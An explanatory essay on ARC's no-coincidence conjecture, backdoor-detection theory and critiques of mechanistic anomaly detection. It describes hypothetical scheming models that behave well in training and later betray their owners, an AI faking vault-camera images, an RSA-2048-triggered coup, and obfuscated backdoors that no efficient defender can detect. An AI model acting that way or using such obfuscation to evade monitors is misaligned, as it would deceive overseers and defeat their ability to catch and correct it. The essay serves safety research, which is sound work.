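Experts disagree about how soon P versus NP will be resolved. In a blog post on 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, sees no good approach and stands by his prediction that neither people nor machines will find a proof in his lifetime. Even if Aaronson is right, refuting ARC's conjecture would take two further advances, first proving NP ≠ coNP and then extending that result to verifiers that may make mistakes. If the conjecture is false for a deep reason, it will probably stay open longer than P versus NP.

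ARC is unlikely to devote much of its researchers' time to the question, because it already regrets the person-year it put into the conjecture that the OpenAI model refuted. Its new executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate the group's technical work, and that ARC is hiring someone to lead this. The possible link to NP = coNP would be a good problem to give to the models, since it is precisely stated and a proof would be informative without requiring anyone to settle P versus NP first.

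## What a proof or a refutation would mean for detecting anomalous behaviour

Suppose the bank's fraud network contains an insider's backdoor, which approves any transfer that carries a secret code. To catch these transfers by ARC's method, the bank would need four things to be true:

- A short explanation exists for the network's normal behaviour.
- Someone can find that explanation at a reasonable cost.
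- The method carries over from circuits with simple random inputs to trained networks and real transfers.
- The explanation separates the insider's transfers from harmless novelties, such as a customer's first payment for a boat.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is only about whether explanations exist, and it covers a single property of reversible circuits. It sets no limit on how long finding the advice may take, and the circuits need not resemble anything that training produces. Property P also concerns all of a circuit's relevant inputs at once, whereas an anomaly detector has to determine why a network gave one particular output.

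### If the conjecture is true

The most useful proof would supply a verifier $V$ whose advice describes a circuit's structure in some general language. Researchers could then try to extend that language to neural networks.

Even this verifier wouldn't certify that a system is safe. Suppose an output ending in $n$ zeros represents a catastrophe, so that P means no relevant input causes one. $V$ may also accept circuits that lack P, such as many of those with $n$ idle wires, so an advice string that it accepts would show only that the circuit has some structure that could make it safe. If $V$ rejects a circuit with every advice string, the circuit lacks P, but if the strings are 1,000 bits long, there are about $10^{301}$ of them to try.

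A proof might also use a verifier whose advice explains nothing. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned by playing against itself, to show how a complete description can fail to be a useful explanation. In principle, a short program and a random seed describe the network completely, because anyone can rerun the training and get the same weights. A verifier could accept such a program as advice just because few networks have such a short description. But we wouldn't learn from the program how the network chooses its moves, or when it would play badly.

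Winer suggests that better advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and he would see continued failure to find one as a serious warning sign.

### If the conjecture is false

A refutation might rely on obfuscated circuits, which satisfy P for a deliberately hidden reason. These circuits couldn't come from a fast generator that provably guarantees P, because $V$ could rerun the generator. But a slower process might hide the reason so well that no verifier could detect it, even with short advice.

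This would be a problem for anyone who receives a model from an untrusted source, but less of one for a developer who watched its training. Winer says ARC wants to record structure as it forms in the weights because of obfuscation. If someone could obfuscate a finished network perfectly, analysing the weights alone would be hopeless in the worst case.

A refutation could instead show that some circuits have P without any discernible structure. P would then be an outrageous coincidence with no reason, which would contradict the intuition behind the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) whole programme. ARC wrote that it might lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction if the conjecture were false, unless the conjecture failed only because ARC had misstated it.

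Dunbar and Aaronson go further and would take a refutation as a sign that circuits nobody can make sense of may be common, in which case they would expect AI models to contain some. They describe the conjecture as a measure of how well methods for examining a model's internals work in the average case. That description fits the condition on random circuits, but $V$ must also accept every circuit with P, so extremely rare exceptions could refute the conjecture.

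If the conjecture is false, every verifier that wrongly accepts few enough random circuits misses some circuit with P at infinitely many sizes. We can list all these verifiers and pick a missed circuit for each in turn, returning to each verifier infinitely often and always moving to a larger size. The resulting collection has at most one circuit of each size and defeats every such verifier. At $n=20$, a circuit in the collection would be as rare as one in about $2^{186{,}000}$.

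A refutation would support Dunbar and Aaronson's reading better if it also applied to a weaker conjecture, which requires $V$ to accept only most of the circuits with P. Inscrutable circuits would then make up a sizeable share of the circuits with P, though circuits with P would still be very rare among all circuits. Even such a refutation wouldn't show what training produces, because training selects networks by their performance on examples and has no obvious way to find a structureless circuit that nobody can recognise.

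A proof would be stronger evidence in one respect, because it would cover every circuit with P, including any designed by an adversary. But it would not show whether anyone could find the explanations.

### What a defender can detect efficiently

Some theorems address how hard detection is. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function $f$. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker produces a backdoored function $f^*$, which must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$ but agree with it on all except a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with its trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full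 description and run it on other inputs.

The attacker has to choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already treats $x^*$ as a special case, and create $f^*$ by moving the special case to another input. In both versions of the game, the defender would then see a function with one odd input, together with a different, ordinary input, and could only guess.

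A defender with unlimited time can win by learning. The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Because $f$ and $f^*$ rarely differ, the sample probably contains no input where they do, so the learned function resembles $f$ whether the suspect function is $f$ or $f^*$. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the method more reliable.

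How well the defence works depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defence is reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, and no defence is reliable otherwise. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and limits the chance of failure to about 0.15%, given enough votes.

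| Functions | Defender's time | Can the defender win reliably? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class with VC dimension $d$ | Unlimited | Only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$ | None |
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently | Polynomial | Yes, for small enough $\varepsilon$ | None |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | One run of the tree | Yes, for small enough $\varepsilon$ | Uniformly random inputs |
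| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial | No | One-way functions and obfuscation |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Polynomial | Unknown | |

The negative result for circuits depends on two unproved assumptions. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits so well that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

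The attacker starts with a function whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. The attacker uses that key to make a "punctured" key that gives the right answer everywhere except at $x^*$. The backdoored circuit uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for $x^*$ hard-coded. Obfuscation hides that the circuit treats $x^*$ specially. The punctured key gives no clue to the right answer there, so no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing at whether the circuit's answer is wrong.

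The original key is only $n$ bits long, and anyone who has it can compute the right answer for $x^*$ and see that the circuit's answer is different. So a short explanation of the anomaly exists, but no efficient program can extract it from the circuit. A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture wouldn't change this. Christiano and colleagues compare the key to the record of a model's training, which a developer might be able to use to detect a trigger despite any obfuscation. They call for versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the attacker built the function.

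Decision trees show how a defender can use structure instead of learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose every tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and $f$ and $f^*$ differ on at most a $2^{-60}$ fraction of inputs, including $x^*$. If $x^*$ reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in $f$ and depth $b$ in $f^*$, the trees differ on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least a $2^{-(a+b)}$ fraction of all inputs. So $a+b$ must be at least 60, and one of the leaves must have a depth of at least 30. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in $f$ with probability at most $1000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore trace the suspicious input through the tree and flag it if its leaf has a depth of at least 30.

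The same idea can fail on Boolean formulas, where it means looking for gates that receive unusual combinations of bits. Thomas Read found a formula that agrees with "$x_n$ and $x_{n-1}$" on every input except the one where only the last bit is 0. On random inputs, each of its gates receives every combination of bits at least an eighth of the time, so no gate receives an unusual combination on the exceptional input. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose the rare condition, which suggests that a defender may need to transform a computation before inspecting it.

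Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, but they acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because their attacker needs a method that works for a random trigger, while a deceptive model does not. They also find defences based on learning unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. They see more promise in defences that examine a model's structure, as the one for decision trees does, but have few examples.

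### Brute facts and things worth explaining

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. ARC's own *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his critical posts.

Matolcsi has some doubts that explanations always exist. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that width, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believed it, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple heuristic argument for it. ARC therefore had to hold that the conjecture was either false or had a simple explanation everyone had missed.

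He worries more about finding explanations for models trained on real data. An explanation has to include some brute facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", but if it includes too many, the model's good behaviour could be one of them.

Demanding deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. A search that is rewarded for unifying facts might use all its resources rediscovering gravity and never reach the parts of the model where deception could be hidden. ARC would have to decide what is worth explaining and what to take for granted, and Matolcsi saw no workable way to do this.

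Models that deal with people or other AI systems raise a related difficulty. Most of us explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff have the goal of keeping them full. We could likewise explain why the vault's cameras show a diamond by saying that a competent AI system has the goal of making them show one. This explanation holds whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the pictures.

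Mark Xu of ARC replied that ordinary training already makes this kind of division. Training to reduce prediction errors leads a language model to memorise presidents' names but compress facts about falling fruit into a general rule, without anyone telling it which to do. Xu hoped that a suitable score for explanations would lead to the same division. Training would not treat the model's deception as a brute fact, so the explanation wouldn't either. Matolcsi was unconvinced because training only has to find a model that performs well, whereas the search for explanations must also expose scheming that doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it.

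Hilton at first hoped to avoid the problem of brute facts. He thought the strongest argument for ARC's work was that it might produce a formal framework good enough to apply to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. He later agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic application to alignment has to deal with brute facts, because realistic models learn from real data. He still expected the problem to be easier once ARC had a definition of an explanation.

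Paul Christiano gave a different answer in 2026, after returning to ARC. He wrote that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, and no longer thinks it needs to divide its effort among different things to explain. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of roughly the same size, covering all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would work out unstructured details as it ran longer on a question. A very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state might need another $n$ bits of advice.

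ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to learn from data. Christiano wants to include roughly the facts that the model could have learned. Winer argues that learning these facts from samples is safe because training has optimised the model to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, while nothing has optimised nature in that way. This argument is weaker for the bank, because fraudsters choose their transfers to fool it.

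Christiano's answer replaces a vague problem with a clearer one, since researchers could no longer dismiss a failure to explain a purely computational system as a brute fact. But he acknowledges that the plan is now much more ambitious, because the explanation has to cover everything the model has learned.

### Harmful anomalies and new situations

Matolcsi's second objection would apply even if ARC had a good explanation of a model's normal behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond stays in the vault. Nothing like this happened in the trusted examples. A detector that counts only a narrow range of reasons as normal would raise the alarm, and Matolcsi suspects that even a new type of drill might set it off.

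A broader definition of normal reasons creates a worse problem, because a scheming model's betrayal could count as normal. Such a model behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later, and it may betray its owners for the same reason.

ARC considered detecting tampering by its fragility. If we delete half the actions in an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. Doing the same to a plan to fake the pictures may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but saw several problems. For example, if the robber also tampers with the cameras and the AI system defends them, deleting half of its defences produces the same kind of contradiction, so the test would flag an honest system. ARC had no solution to this problem when Matolcsi left.

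ARC also studied an easier case in which a slow, trusted model can do the same tasks as a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then any input on which their answers would differ, and the detector must identify it without running the slow model. Even here, the two models might have little in common internally. For example, Matolcsi couldn't see how to match the activations of a fast chess network with the steps of a slow model that searches every possible continuation.

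Christiano had already considered that some mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart. His example, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test $n$, one picks a random number $a$ and checks whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. But 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, also passes for every $a$, because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor, all happen to divide 560. A program that used only this test could not tell whether a number passed because it was prime or because of a coincidence like this.

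Better tests can distinguish 561 from a prime. The number $67^2$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 561, but when $n$ is prime, a square leaves remainder 1 on division by $n$ only if the number squared leaves remainder 1 or $n-1$. One such test finds 67 by working backwards from the Fermat calculation. But people knew the Fermat test long before they found reliable ways to improve it, and Christiano saw no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one. If no efficient test can recognise tampering, then understanding the model perfectly would not help. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and is enough to rule out tampering.

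By 2026, according to Winer, nobody had turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC had mostly set it aside. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a way to get some of the same benefits from an estimator. One could use it to estimate the probability that a later investigation of the incident would find something horribly wrong, instead of asking whether the model acted for normal reasons. This probability should jump when a model begins to seize control. It should stay low for the vault's nanobots if an investigation would find the diamond safe. But a model that could fool any investigation would also go undetected by this method, and Christiano says philosophical work remains on how to refer to the causes of our observations.

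### Triggers too rare to train against

Matolcsi's third objection, which concerns low probability estimation, is that some triggers are too rare for even a very good estimator to help. His post cites an old example of Christiano's about RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large secret primes. A model could behave well until it sees those primes, and then attempt a coup. The model can check the primes by multiplying them, but nobody can put them in a test today. A random guess of the right length would hit one of them with probability around $10^{-308}$. Even a perfect estimator would report a risk of about that size, and training the model to reduce such a small estimate would probably have no effect.

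The risk of more ordinary failures can be hard to estimate because the relevant facts are in the data. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. The risk depends on how often real prompts are all three, and the model's weights might contain no information about that.

ARC's usual reply was that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi accepts that this might be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but says it would make the estimates less useful for predicting everyday misbehaviour. A scheming model might also have its own estimate of how likely its signal is. Extracting that estimate would mean getting information the model has but doesn't report, which is the problem ARC started with.

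Hilton counted such tiny estimates among the objections that worried him most. ARC acknowledged the RSA-2048 problem and thought it would need more sophisticated methods, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. A detector that runs while the model is in use has an advantage because it has access to the factors when they arrive. The defender in the backdoor game has the same advantage, but can still lose if the attacker has obfuscated the model.

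### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says its plan rests mainly on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, which he considers less likely than not, is that finding the explanation for an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself.

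Christiano argues for the second bet on the grounds that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Training now finds much more complicated patterns automatically, so a similar process might find explanations for them. One reader said that this sounded like a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the bet might well fail but had little to do with P = NP. Finding advice for an arbitrary circuit may be extremely hard, but ARC only needs explanations for networks that training can produce, and it hopes to build those explanations during training. He is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

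He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the methods to models trained on real data, and to answer questions about their behaviour that sampling can't. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the chance of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

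Based on these figures, a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would probably change little. Christiano doesn't put a number on "very likely", but if it means 90%, even complete certainty that explanations exist would raise ARC's chance of success only from 10% to about 11%, and the conjecture covers much less than the claim that explanations exist. A refutation could lower the chance by more, but only to the extent that trained networks resemble the circuits that refute the conjecture.

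Progress on finding explanations would tell us more than a proof or refutation of the conjecture. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the tiny models in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months of his return (February to August 2027).
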